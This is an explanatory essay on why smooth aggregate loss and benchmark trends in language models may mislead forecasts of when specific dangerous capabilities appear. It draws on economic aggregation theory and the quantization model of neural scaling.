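# Why smooth aggregate benchmark trends may mislead forecasts of specific dangerous capabilities

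## What an aggregate curve shows and what a capability forecast asks

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. The companies that build these models track their progress with a few summary numbers. Some of these numbers average a model's errors over a large body of text, and others combine its results on many tests. An aggregate curve plots one of these numbers against computing power, model size or date. These curves have been surprisingly regular, which makes them useful for forecasting how strong the next models will be. Some forecasters also use them to try to predict when a model will first be able to do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a company's network unaided or talk a novice through making a biological weapon. This narrower use is disputed, first of all because of what goes into the curves.

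### Loss and scaling laws

The simplest of these numbers is the loss, a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The model's loss is the average over all tokens in a body of text that it did not see in training, and lower is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

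In November 2026, OpenAI published its own models' losses for the first time, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). The losses, which overfeed.news lists in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of 0.37 on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.76 means 0.47. Nobody could work out from this increase of ten percentage points alone that the later model would produce new mathematics.

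A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a loss or score to compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), model size or data. The simplest version is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants estimated from models already trained. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent. The method's best-known success is with GPT-4. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance by extending a trend fitted to small models, which together took about 0.1 percent of the resources GPT-4 did. The chart of this trend covers a ten-billion-fold range of compute.

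Loss leaves out a large part of training because it describes a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model only predicts text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) found little difference on OpenAI's own chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is almost three years newer, so loss alone would suggest that OpenAI had made little progress in that time.

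### Benchmarks and general capability scores

Researchers measure what finished models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The headline result is usually an average. BIG-Bench, a broad test of language abilities, is typical. Bowman reproduces results for 202 of its tasks, which vary enough that their average is a fair measure of how good a model is at things people do with text. Any benchmark eventually stops distinguishing the best models, because they all score close to 100 percent. A hard benchmark also can't distinguish models for a while after its release, because they all score near zero.

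A general capability score gets round this by estimating one number per model from many benchmarks, old and new, easy and hard. The example that comes up most often in forecasting is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI uses a statistical formula to estimate how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and to place all models on a common scale. The zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. S-shaped curves, one for each benchmark, give the numbers meaning by showing the score that a model with a given ECI should get. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and says that it is meant to capture a broad underlying capability "rather than performance on specific skills".

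A smooth aggregate can still change slope, so extending last year's line can give a wrong forecast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Different aggregates can also diverge, as the OpenAI chart already suggests. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast the ECI of reasoning models with downloadable weights rises over time if the loss of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. The estimated rate is about half that of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. The trend in "general ability" therefore depends on the measure chosen, even before anyone asks about a specific skill.

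### Questions about one capability

Safety policy is mostly concerned with specific capabilities rather than an average over 202 language tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which a developer specifies in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To assess it, evaluators may have novices work through a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

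The forecaster then wants to date the capability onset, which is the first time a model passes a stated success level on a stated task under stated conditions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record ECI of 174. They also reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users and reconstructing the holes they closed. The ECI score is an aggregate level of ability, while the Firefox result is a specific task completed at a stated cost under stated conditions. A company that runs Firefox on ten thousand computers would much rather have known in advance when the Firefox result would occur.

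Forecasters can predict an aggregate benchmark score by extending its curve, but to forecast a specific dangerous capability they have to give a date, or better, a spread of probabilities over dates, for a single event that has not happened yet. There are no earlier onsets of the same capability to fit a line through, so they have to use other data, and the aggregate curve is the obvious choice.

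### The slice and the average

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear statement of why smooth aggregate trends can mislead forecasts of specific capabilities. The paper combined two observations that its team, all at Anthropic and including Kaplan, acknowledged were already known. Bowman credits a 2021 text by Jacob Steinhardt with the point that specific skills are hard to foresee. Loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and model size, and this fall is accompanied, on average, by better results on many tasks. But performance on a specific task can change abruptly, and the paper warns that smooth scaling in general does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task.

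Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) got less than 1 percent of the sums right. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. Gopher, a model family from the AI company DeepMind, showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, where blind guessing scores 25 percent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter version reached 60. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when model size doubled, after changing very little while size grew roughly a hundredfold.

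These examples are slightly weaker evidence of abruptness than they look. The addition figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so accuracy could have climbed steadily over that thirteenfold range and produced the same three numbers. The cases were also chosen to illustrate abruptness, so they cannot show how common it is.

Ganguli and colleagues' reasoning is stronger than their examples. They write that any specific task is "a tiny slice" of what the model's output covers, and a slice can change fast while the whole stays smooth. Suppose that one token in a million of the test text is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a new model goes from very poor to nearly perfect on those tokens, so that its loss on them drops from 3 to 0.1. The overall loss falls by 2.9 millionths, which is too small to see in OpenAI's published figures, since they have two decimal places.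 Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average, and they concede that it is unclear when or why abrupt changes occur.

The slice argument shows that a smooth average can include tasks on which performance improves abruptly. It doesn't show that those improvements are unpredictable, though people sometimes confuse the two claims. Water boils abruptly, but we can predict when by measuring its temperature. Similarly, if models always learned three-digit addition at the same loss, the suddenness of the improvement wouldn't prevent forecasters from predicting when it would happen.

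Benchmarks have the same structure. Suppose a benchmark has 200 equally weighted tasks, each of which a model either solves or fails, and a model solves 80 of them, for a score of 40 percent. Solving one more task raises the score by half a point, whether the task is to spell a word backwards or to write a working attack on a browser. Now suppose a scaling law correctly predicts that the next model will score exactly 45 percent. If that model still solves the original 80 tasks, it also solves ten of the 120 that the first model failed, and there are more than 100 trillion ways to choose those ten. If the browser attack is among the 120, a forecaster who has this perfect forecast of the average but knows nothing else can only give the attack a 10 in 120 chance of being solved, or about 8 percent.

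But suppose the forecaster also knows that models always master these tasks in the same order and that the browser attack is 95th. Then a model will succeed at it once the average reaches 47.5 percent. The next model will fail, and the one after will probably succeed. From the average, a forecaster can work out which tasks a model can do if the order is fixed, but only a base rate if there is no order. Real benchmarks lie somewhere in between, and the BIG-Bench results are not encouraging. Performance over the 202 tasks tends to rise with scale, but Bowman notes that individual tasks may improve gradually, improve abruptly, stay level, get worse or fluctuate.

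### Two positions

On one view, specific capabilities follow general ability closely enough that a forecaster can use it to predict when they will appear. The main argument is that they share a cause. Pachocki maintains that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, most skills should improve together, with only small exceptions. The correlations give this some support. Ganguli and colleagues themselves say that larger models typically make significant gains across the board, and Raschka, who stresses that loss does not measure success at tasks, is struck by how well it still matches the performance people perceive. Epoch AI applies this view by using its index to predict expected benchmark scores. However, a benchmark score is itself an average, so accurate predictions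 of it do not automatically carry over to one dangerous task.

The other position is that averages hide what matters. Bowman compares a larger model to a "mystery box", because the company training it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes them as saying that the way models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, "even for developers", and that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. A small test by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, is consistent with the point about benchmarks. The two models with the highest ECI scores both fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects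 of its own employees on tasks from its own work. For dangerous capabilities, the worrying error is a score that understates what a model can do. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

Both camps use OpenAI's loss chart as a test case. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, matches the successive drops in loss with fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems, but only after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied to the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His objection is fair but not quite decisive, since OpenAI had kept the numbers to itself and outsiders had little to predict from. Pachocki's own forecast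 is open to the same objection. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not specify which ones.

Both camps accept the smooth curves but disagree about how closely individual skills follow them. A forecaster can investigate this in steps, and their order matters. The first step is to explain why the aggregate is smooth, using economists' theory of totals built from units that each switch on or off. The next is to define the onset of a capability, because its date can shift with the scoring rule and the success level. The forecaster can then check whether a general score can date that onset, and collect whatever data on the spread of skills the score leaves out. The resulting method needs a backtest on past results withheld during fitting, followed by a comparison with what models actually came to do in hacking and biology. The forecast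 itself, with its probabilities, release dates and margins for warning, comes last.

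## How economics derives smooth totals from all-or-nothing units

Economists often describe a country's output with one smooth formula. The best known is the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A·L^α·K^β, where Y is output, L is labour (not loss, as in the previous section), K is capital such as machines, and A, α and β are constants. In this formula, a little more labour always yields a little more output, and extra labour can always make up for missing machines. Individual workplaces are much more rigid. A bus needs one driver, and adding a second driver doesn't let it carry more passengers. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that rigid production units can add up to exactly a Cobb-Douglas function if their requirements differ in a particular way. The quantization model, a theory of how language models learn, has a similar structure, with skills in place of workplaces.

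### One input

The small production units in Houthakker's model are called cells. Suppose each cell either makes one unit of output a day or stands idle. Cell 1 needs one hour of labour to make its unit, cell 2 needs two hours, cell 3 needs three, and so on. An owner runs a cell only if its output is worth at least as much as the wages. If an hour's wage is a tenth of a unit of output, only cells 1 to 10 cover their wages. Together they use 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 hours of labour and make 10 units. If the wage falls to a twentieth of a unit, 20 cells run, using 210 hours and making 20 units.

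In general, n cells use n(n + 1)/2 hours to make n units, so output is close to the square root of twice the labour. This approximation gives 10.5 units for 55 hours and 20.5 for 210 hours, where the exact outputs are 10 and 20. Doubling output takes almost four times as much labour because each new cell is less efficient than the one before. The square root describes only the total. Each cell makes nothing until the wage is low enough, then makes one unit however much further the wage falls. The steps in the total are easy to see when ten cells are running, but when ten thousand are running, one more raises output by only a hundredth of a percent.

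The labour supply can determine the wage in this example. If 210 hours are available, the wage has to fall to about a twentieth of a unit before employers will hire all of them. *Activity Analysis* (ten Raa, 2021) shows that a planner maximising output from a fixed supply of inputs would choose the same cells as the market, running the profitable ones at full capacity and leaving the others idle.

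The distribution of the cells' labour requirements determines the shape of the total output curve, and the square root comes from their even spacing. Suppose the capacity of cells needing x hours per unit is proportional to x^(a−1), for some positive a. Total output is then proportional to L^(a/(a+1)). Even spacing means a = 1, which gives the square root. If a = 2, cells needing 20 hours per unit have twice the capacity of those needing 10, and output is proportional to L^(2/3).

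### Two inputs

If cells also need machine time, a cell of type (x, y) uses x hours of labour and y hours of machine time for each unit of output, and neither can replace the other. If the hourly wage is w and the hourly rent of a machine is r, both measured in units of output, the cell covers its costs when w·x + r·y ≤ 1. On a chart with x on one axis and y on the other, the cells that run fill a triangle with corners at the origin, at 1/w on the labour axis and at 1/r on the machine axis. A lower wage extends the triangle to include cells that use more labour.

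Houthakker assumed that the capacity at each point of this chart is proportional to x^(a−1)·y^(b−1), a power law in both requirements. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, go through the derivation, which has four steps:

1. Integrate capacity over the triangle to get total output. Changing variables to u = w·x and v = r·y turns the triangle into a fixed one, u + v ≤ 1, so its integral is a constant. What remains is that Y is proportional to w^(−a)·r^(−b).
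2. Integrate again, this time multiplying each cell's capacity by its labour requirement, to get total labour. The result is w·L = Y·a/(a+b+1), which means that wages always take the same share of output. In the same way, r·K = Y·b/(a+b+1).
3. Rearrange these two equations. The wage is proportional to Y/L and the rent to Y/K.
4. Put both into the result of the first step. Y is then proportional to (L/Y)^a·(K/Y)^b, so Y^(a+b+1) is proportional to L^a·K^b.

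Taking the root gives Houthakker's theorem: output is proportional to L^(a/(a+b+1))·K^(b/(a+b+1)), which is a Cobb-Douglas function. Labour and capital can therefore replace each other smoothly in the whole economy, although neither input can replace the other within any single cell.

If a = b = 1, both exponents are one third, and doubling labour and machines together raises output by only 59 percent. According to ten Raa, returns decrease because each cell has limited capacity. The best cells are soon full, and further inputs have to go to worse ones. The third of output that doesn't go to labour or machines is profit for the owners of the better cells. Without capacity limits, cell 1 in the earlier example would employ everyone, and output would equal the hours worked. Chambers and Toda (2026), in *Linearity, Geometry, and Substitution in Aggregate Production*, study the general case of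 units that can grow without limit at constant returns. They find that the total can be exactly linear over whole ranges of input combinations, because the economy grows by scaling up the units already running.

If labour doubles while the number of machines stays the same, and both exponents are one third, output rises by 26 percent, the wage falls by 37 percent and the rent of machines rises by 26 percent. German reunification is ten Raa's real-world case, because East German workers joined an economy whose capital had not grown in proportion. If the wage and the rent both start at 0.1, a cell that needs 9 hours of labour and 2 of machine time at first costs 1.1 per unit and stands idle. After the change it costs about 0.82 and opens. The cost of a cell that needs 1 hour of labour and 8.5 of machine time rises from 0.95 to about 1.13, so it closes. Some cells therefore close even as total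 output rises smoothly. Cells open in a fixed order, from the least demanding to the most, when there is only one input, but with two inputs the order depends on which one is becoming cheaper.

The power law is a strong assumption. Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018), in *The Urban Wage Premium*, call Houthakker's result "fine-tuned" to it. Agaltsov, Molchanov and Shananin (2018), in *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution*, add that it implies some capacity at input requirements near zero, so the economy contains cells that make output from almost nothing. These are good objections to the Cobb-Douglas form, which could at best hold over a limited range. They matter less for smoothness, because other distributions of thresholds give different smooth totals. ten Raa notes that the beta distributions generate several of the functions economists use most.

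The total is smooth only if no single unit is large. If cell 11 could make 50 units instead of one, output would jump from 10 to 60 when it opened. Gómez-Liévano and colleagues describe related work by Xavier Gabaix on fluctuations in output, in which shocks to firms' productivity don't cancel in the total if their distribution is heavy-tailed, and the largest firms dominate the total.

### The inverse problem

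Houthakker derived the total from the distribution of thresholds. Economists soon asked whether they could work out the distribution from the total alone. According to ten Raa, Levhari gave an early answer in 1968 for the case of one variable input. Levhari started from the CES function, a more general relative of Cobb-Douglas, and found the distribution of capacity that would produce it. *Production functions and distributions of unit factor productivities* (Growiec, 2008) derives another link that works in both directions.

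With one input, the thresholds are easy to recover from the totals. When output in the first example rises from 10 to 11, labour rises from 55 hours to 66, so the cell that has just opened must need 11 hours. Repeating this calculation along the curve gives every threshold up to the current one. Agaltsov and colleagues give the general formula in terms of profits. If the hourly wage is 1 and the price of a unit of output is p, a cell that needs x hours earns p − x when that is positive. Total profits are 45 at a price of 10, 55 at a price of 11 and 66 at a price of 12. The increases, 10 and 11, are the numbers of cells running, and the difference between them is the one cell that needs 11 hours. In calculus terms, the distribution of thresholds is the second derivative of total profit.

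Second derivatives are very sensitive to errors. If a statistician records the middle figure as 55.5 instead of 55, an error of less than 1 percent, both increases become 10.5 and cell 11 disappears from the estimate. Real data therefore give, at best, a blurred distribution.

Agaltsov and colleagues report that with several inputs, the total still determines the distribution, under a mild condition on how fast capacity grows. Two different distributions can't give the same total profit at every combination of prices within a range, even a narrow one. But recovering the distribution requires observing profits across such a range, and a single historical path of wages and rents doesn't provide that. They also recall that some totals can't come from any set of such cells. CES functions with constant returns can't, for example, but those with decreasing returns can, unless the inputs are perfect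 substitutes. The shape of a total can therefore rule out some accounts of the units that produce it.

The curve also contains no information about cells that haven't opened yet. The data up to 55 hours of labour determine only the thresholds up to 10 hours. If the next cell needed 30 hours rather than 11, the curve so far would look the same. Extending the square root beyond 55 hours means assuming that the even spacing continues.

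The total also doesn't show which cell has which requirement. Suppose that two idle cells, one in Lyon that needs 14 hours per unit and one in Turin that needs 90, swap requirements. Total labour, output and profit stay the same at every wage, but the Turin cell now opens first. Aggregate data, however precise, can't distinguish these two cases, but an engineer can by measuring the Lyon cell's requirement. A forecaster needs that information to predict from the aggregate curve when the cell will open. If the engineer measures the requirement at 14 hours, the forecaster can work out that the cell will open when total output reaches 14 units and total labour reaches 105 hours. If she can only place it between 12 and 18 hours, the forecast is that the cell will open at between 78 and 171 hours of total labour.

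Sometimes there is no fixed distribution to recover. Agaltsov and colleagues describe two industries whose products people use only together, such as engines and the other parts of a car. The first industry has one technology. The second has two, with more combined capacity than the first industry can match, so one of them has to stand partly idle. Which one depends on the relative prices of the resources they use. Suppose that one engine plant uses a lot of energy and the other a lot of labour. The first plant has priority when energy is cheap, but the second takes priority when energy becomes expensive, so the distribution that described the pair of industries at the old prices is wrong at the new ones. They suggest that this probably explains why industrial power use fell so fast in rich countries after the energy crisis of the 1970s.

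### Units that switch together

Houthakker's cells open one after another because their requirements differ. If many units switch at once, the total jumps. Economists have studied this mainly in prices and investment, where firms tend to act rarely and in large steps.

Caplin and Spulber (1987), in *Menu Costs and the Neutrality of Money*, consider firms that pay a fixed cost each time they change a price, like a restaurant that has to print new menus. Each firm lets inflation erode its price relative to the general price level until it reaches a lower limit, then raises it to an upper limit in one jump. Suppose the limits are 10 percent apart and firms' relative prices are spread evenly between them. If the money supply grows by 1 percent, the tenth of firms nearest the lower limit raise their prices by 10 percent each and the rest do nothing, so the average price rises by 1 percent. The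 firms that raised their prices are now at the top of the range, so the spread is still even and the next 1 percent works the same way. The price level therefore keeps pace with the money supply, even though each firm changes its price only occasionally.

In this economy, a price index rises by 1 percent whichever firms raise their prices, so it can't be used to predict which firm will raise its price next. But a firm's own price is enough to predict when that firm will raise it. If the price is 3 percent above the lower limit, the firm will raise it after 3 percent more inflation.

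The result depends on money growing without jumps. Caplin and Spulber warn that a jump in the price level acts as "a coordinating device", because it makes many firms adjust at once and destroys the even spread. Suppose for simplicity that firms compare their prices with the money supply, and that it grows by 4 percent overnight. The 40 percent of firms nearest the lower limit all raise their prices at once and land together at the top of the range. Over the next 6 percent of money growth, the remaining firms change their prices gradually, as before. Then no firm changes its price for 4 percent of money growth, after which the original 40 percent all move together again. A forecast that extended the smooth curve would miss both the pause in prices and the jump that follows.

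Caplin and Spulber point out that such bunching need not last, because firms' relative prices become independent of one another over time if the firms use slightly different limits. But if inflation suddenly becomes faster and less regular, all firms may widen the range between their limits to save on menu costs. Few prices then change until real money balances have risen far enough to set off a burst of increases.

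Investment raises the same problem, and the evidence on totals is mixed. Caballero and Engel (1999), in *Explaining Investment Dynamics in U.S. Manufacturing*, model firms that are more likely to invest the further their capacity is from what they need. Suppose a firm with a gap of 10 percent has a 4 percent chance of closing it this year, and a firm with a gap of 20 percent has a 16 percent chance. If every firm's gap doubles from 10 to 20 percent, average investment rises eightfold, from 0.4 to 3.2 percent of capacity. A linear model would predict that it doubles. Caballero and Engel found that their model fitted postwar investment in US manufacturing sectors substantially better than the standard linear models, including on data not used to fit it. In an earlier version, Caballero and Engel (1994), the nonlinear model produces brisker expansions and, to a lesser extent, sharper contractions.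 A linear model could look adequate in quiet years even as firms' gaps widened enough to produce the next boom.

Khan and Thomas (2008), in *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment*, dispute how much this matters for the economy as a whole. They built the first model that matched how investment rates vary across plants. Lumpy investment had substantial effects on total investment when they ignored the supply of labour and capital, but these effects became "quantitatively irrelevant" once they included it. When many plants want to expand in the same year, they compete for the same workers and savings, which raises wages and interest rates and leads some plants to wait. An earlier version of the paper found that differences in productivity between plants made total investment far less irregular, even before wages and interest rates responded.

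The question is still open because the smoothing depends on how interest rates behave. Thomas Winberry, in *Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles*, matches his model to both the lumpiness of individual firms' investment and the observed movements of interest rates. In his model, investment responds more strongly to shocks in expansions than in recessions, which the linear models miss. But the answer would make little difference for forecasting a single plant's investment. In Khan and Thomas's model, plants still invest in bursts when their total is smooth, and the smoothing can delay a plant's investment for reasons unrelated to that plant.

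### Many inputs in one index

The examples so far treat capital as a single quantity that every cell uses. But capital includes both lorries and blast furnaces, and a formula that uses one number for capital has to combine them. Economists call this problem exact aggregation, and its conditions are very strict. Chambers and Toda stress that it is separate from the problem of adding up the output of many units.

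For total output to be a well-defined function of an economy's inputs and technology, Baqaee and Farhi require that people buy goods in the same proportions at every level of income, and that nothing such as a tax or monopoly pricing distorts the market. Even then, a group of inputs can form a single index only if every input outside the group substitutes equally well for each member. Lorries and robots could both count as "capital", for example, if workers could replace either equally easily, whatever the supply of each. Baqaee and Farhi prove that this condition generically fails, which means that even if it holds, a tiny change to the economy can break it. In a special case that Franklin Fisher analysed in 1965, the machines of different firms form a single capital index only if all the firms have the same production function, apart from a factor for how efficient their machines are.

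An inexact index can still work well for small changes, and Baqaee and Farhi show that economists can always match the effect of such changes by weighting each input by its share of revenue. The errors are second-order, so they grow as the economy moves away from the point where the weights were set. To illustrate the size of these errors, Baqaee and Farhi revisit a study of how cheaper equipment widened the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers in the United States. When they replaced the study's single production function with a model of many linked sectors, the estimated contribution of cheaper equipment fell by 20 percent. They present this as a demonstration of the method rather than a firm finding about wages.

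In a 1966 example by Paul Samuelson, a unit has more than one threshold. A producer can make a good with 7 hours of labour one year before delivery, or with 2 hours two years before delivery and another 6 at delivery. At an interest rate of zero, the methods cost 7 and 8 hours' wages, so the first is cheaper. At 75 percent, interest on the early wages raises the costs to 12.25 and 12.125, making the second cheaper. At 150 percent, the costs are 17.5 and 18.5, and the first is cheaper again. As the interest rate rises, the producer switches to the second method at 50 percent and back to the first at 100 percent. An observer who saw the first switch and assumed that units switch only once would wrongly expect the producer to keep using the second method above 100 percent.

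This example came out of a long dispute between economists in Cambridge, England, who attacked the use of a single figure for capital, and others in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who defended it. Samuelson conceded on behalf of the defenders, but most economists kept using aggregate production functions. Baqaee and Farhi attribute this to the functions being easy to use and needing very little data, and to the critics having no workable replacement.

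### Predicting the total and predicting a unit

Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches made a stronger practical case for aggregates in 1960. Their article "Is aggregation necessarily bad?" presented calculations in which predicting a total with a single equation did no harm and could even help. Many economists had assumed that it was best to write an equation for each unit and add up the results. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009), a reply to the article, cites Robert Solow's remark that this belief in disaggregation was one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices". Equations for single units are often poor because they leave out something that matters. If they all leave out the same thing, their errors add up, and one equation for the total may avoid that error.

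Suppose that 100 firms each invest about 100 a year, for a total of 10,000. An economist predicts each firm's investment from its own sales. The typical error has two parts, 10 from events at that firm alone and 2 from general business conditions, which her equations omit and which push all firms the same way. When she adds up the predictions, the firms' own errors partly cancel and total about 100, while the shared errors don't cancel and total 200. The combined typical error is about 224, or 2.2 percent of total investment. Now she tries a single equation that predicts total investment from total sales, using no data on individual firms. Total sales rise and fall with business conditions, so suppose this removes the shared error entirely. Her typical error falls to 100, or 1 percent.

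Almost all of this advantage disappears if she wants to predict one particular firm. She can divide the forecast total by 100 and use that average as the firm's forecast, but events at the firm still produce a typical error of 10, or 10 percent of its investment. The error is larger if the firm differs permanently from the average. The poor equation for that firm had a typical error of about 10.2, so the improvement is negligible at best. The aggregate forecast was accurate because the firms' own errors largely cancelled each other, which can't happen when she forecasts a single firm.

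Grunfeld and Griliches' argument also doesn't imply that individual units behave like the total. In *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) generalised their criterion for choosing between the two kinds of equation and devised a test of "perfect aggregation", which holds if all units respond in the same way or if the mix of conditions across units stays constant over time. They applied the test to the demand for workers in 40 British industries and firmly rejected perfect aggregation. *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems* similarly reports that the factors explaining differences in research and development spending between American manufacturing industries differ markedly from those explaining differences between firms within an industry. A forecaster who applied the industry-level relationship to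 a single firm could therefore emphasise the wrong causes, even if that relationship predicted the industry's total well.

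## How loss and benchmark curves average over separate skills

Houthakker explained a smooth total as the sum of rigid units with different requirements. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for scaling laws in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They argued that loss falls smoothly because it averages over a huge number of separate skills, each learned at its own scale. They call these skills quanta, after Planck's indivisible packets of energy. A quantum might be a fact, such as the capital of Peru, or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list.

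### The quantization model

The theory makes three assumptions. The first is that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, each of which a network either has or hasn't learned. The second is that networks learn the most frequently needed skills first. The third is that how often skills are needed follows a power law, in which the kth most frequently needed skill helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

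For the basic derivation, Michaud and colleagues also assume that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that learning a skill always lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that depend on it. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor that a model with every skill would reach, then comes entirely from skills the model lacks. The scaling laws follow in four steps:

1. A model with the first n skills still makes extra errors on tokens that need skill n + 1, n + 2 and so on. Adding up k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity gives approximately n^(−α)/α, so the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α).
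2. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to the model size N. The excess loss is then proportional to N^(−α).
3. If data are the limit instead, suppose that a network learns a skill once its training data contain some fixed number of examples, τ. With D tokens of data there are about D·p examples of a skill that a share p of tokens needs, so the rarest skill the network learns is the one with D·p = τ. This makes D proportional to n^(α+1).
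4. Eliminating n from steps 1 and 3 makes the excess loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

They also tried other assumptions about how much each skill helps, and got either the same power law or one with a small logarithmic correction.

The last step uses the same algebra as the one-input economy. In that economy, output grows as x^a and labour as x^(a+1), where x is the highest labour requirement among the cells that run, and eliminating x gives the exponent a/(a+1). Here the rank n replaces x, and the exponent is negative because loss falls.

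The mechanisms are less alike than the formulas. Labour used in one cell is unavailable to the others, so the economist adds up the requirements of all the cells. But the same training text serves every skill at once, so only the requirement of the rarest learned skill matters. In the economy, prices explain why the least demanding cells open first. Networks have no equivalent, so Michaud and colleagues assume that a well-trained network learns the most useful skills first. Extra parameters and extra data extend the same list of skills in the same order, unlike extra labour and extra machines in the two-input economy. Finally, the cells don't depend on one another, whereas a network may need one skill before it can learn another.

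### Parity tasks and Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to satisfy its assumptions, with 500 subtasks. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 show which subtask applies, and the last 100 are random. In each subtask, the network must report whether the sum of a different set of three random bits, such as bits 7, 31 and 80, is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits gives no clue to the answer, so there is little room for partial success. With α set at 0.4, the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

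The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained on up to 5 million examples. Loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different points, and the average over all 500 subtasks fell along a smooth power law. The drops followed the order of subtask frequency only roughly, even though the data was designed for the theory. The slope of the power law didn't always match the theory either. Over the course of training, the exponent should have been 0.29 but was 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes. Results were also noisier when model size varied, possibly because a network's random starting values affected which subtasks it learned.

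The more important test used Pythia, a family of open language models. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For the six smaller models, the mean loss followed a power law with α of about 0.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it was off the trend.

The losses on individual tokens fit the idea of separate skills less well. If every token depended on one skill, a histogram of losses should have two humps, one for tokens whose skill the model has and one for the rest, but it doesn't. This objection is fairly weak by itself, because tokens may differ in how hard they are to guess without the relevant skill, which would spread out the second hump. The bigger problem is that loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once.

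The theory can accommodate this if most tokens depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling these tokens polygenic and tokens that depend on one skill monogenic. Suppose a token depends equally on the skills at ranks 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Its loss falls in three steps spread over a hundredfold range of model sizes, so the decline looks gradual. If the ranks are 900, 1,000 and 1,100, the steps are close enough to look like one jump. The same would hold for a whole task, so performance on it can improve gradually even if the model learns each of the required skills suddenly.

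This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. Almost any curve for a single token can be described as a sum of enough small steps, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. Some tokens showed a single sharp drop, but the study had only one model of each size, so some of these drops could be noise.

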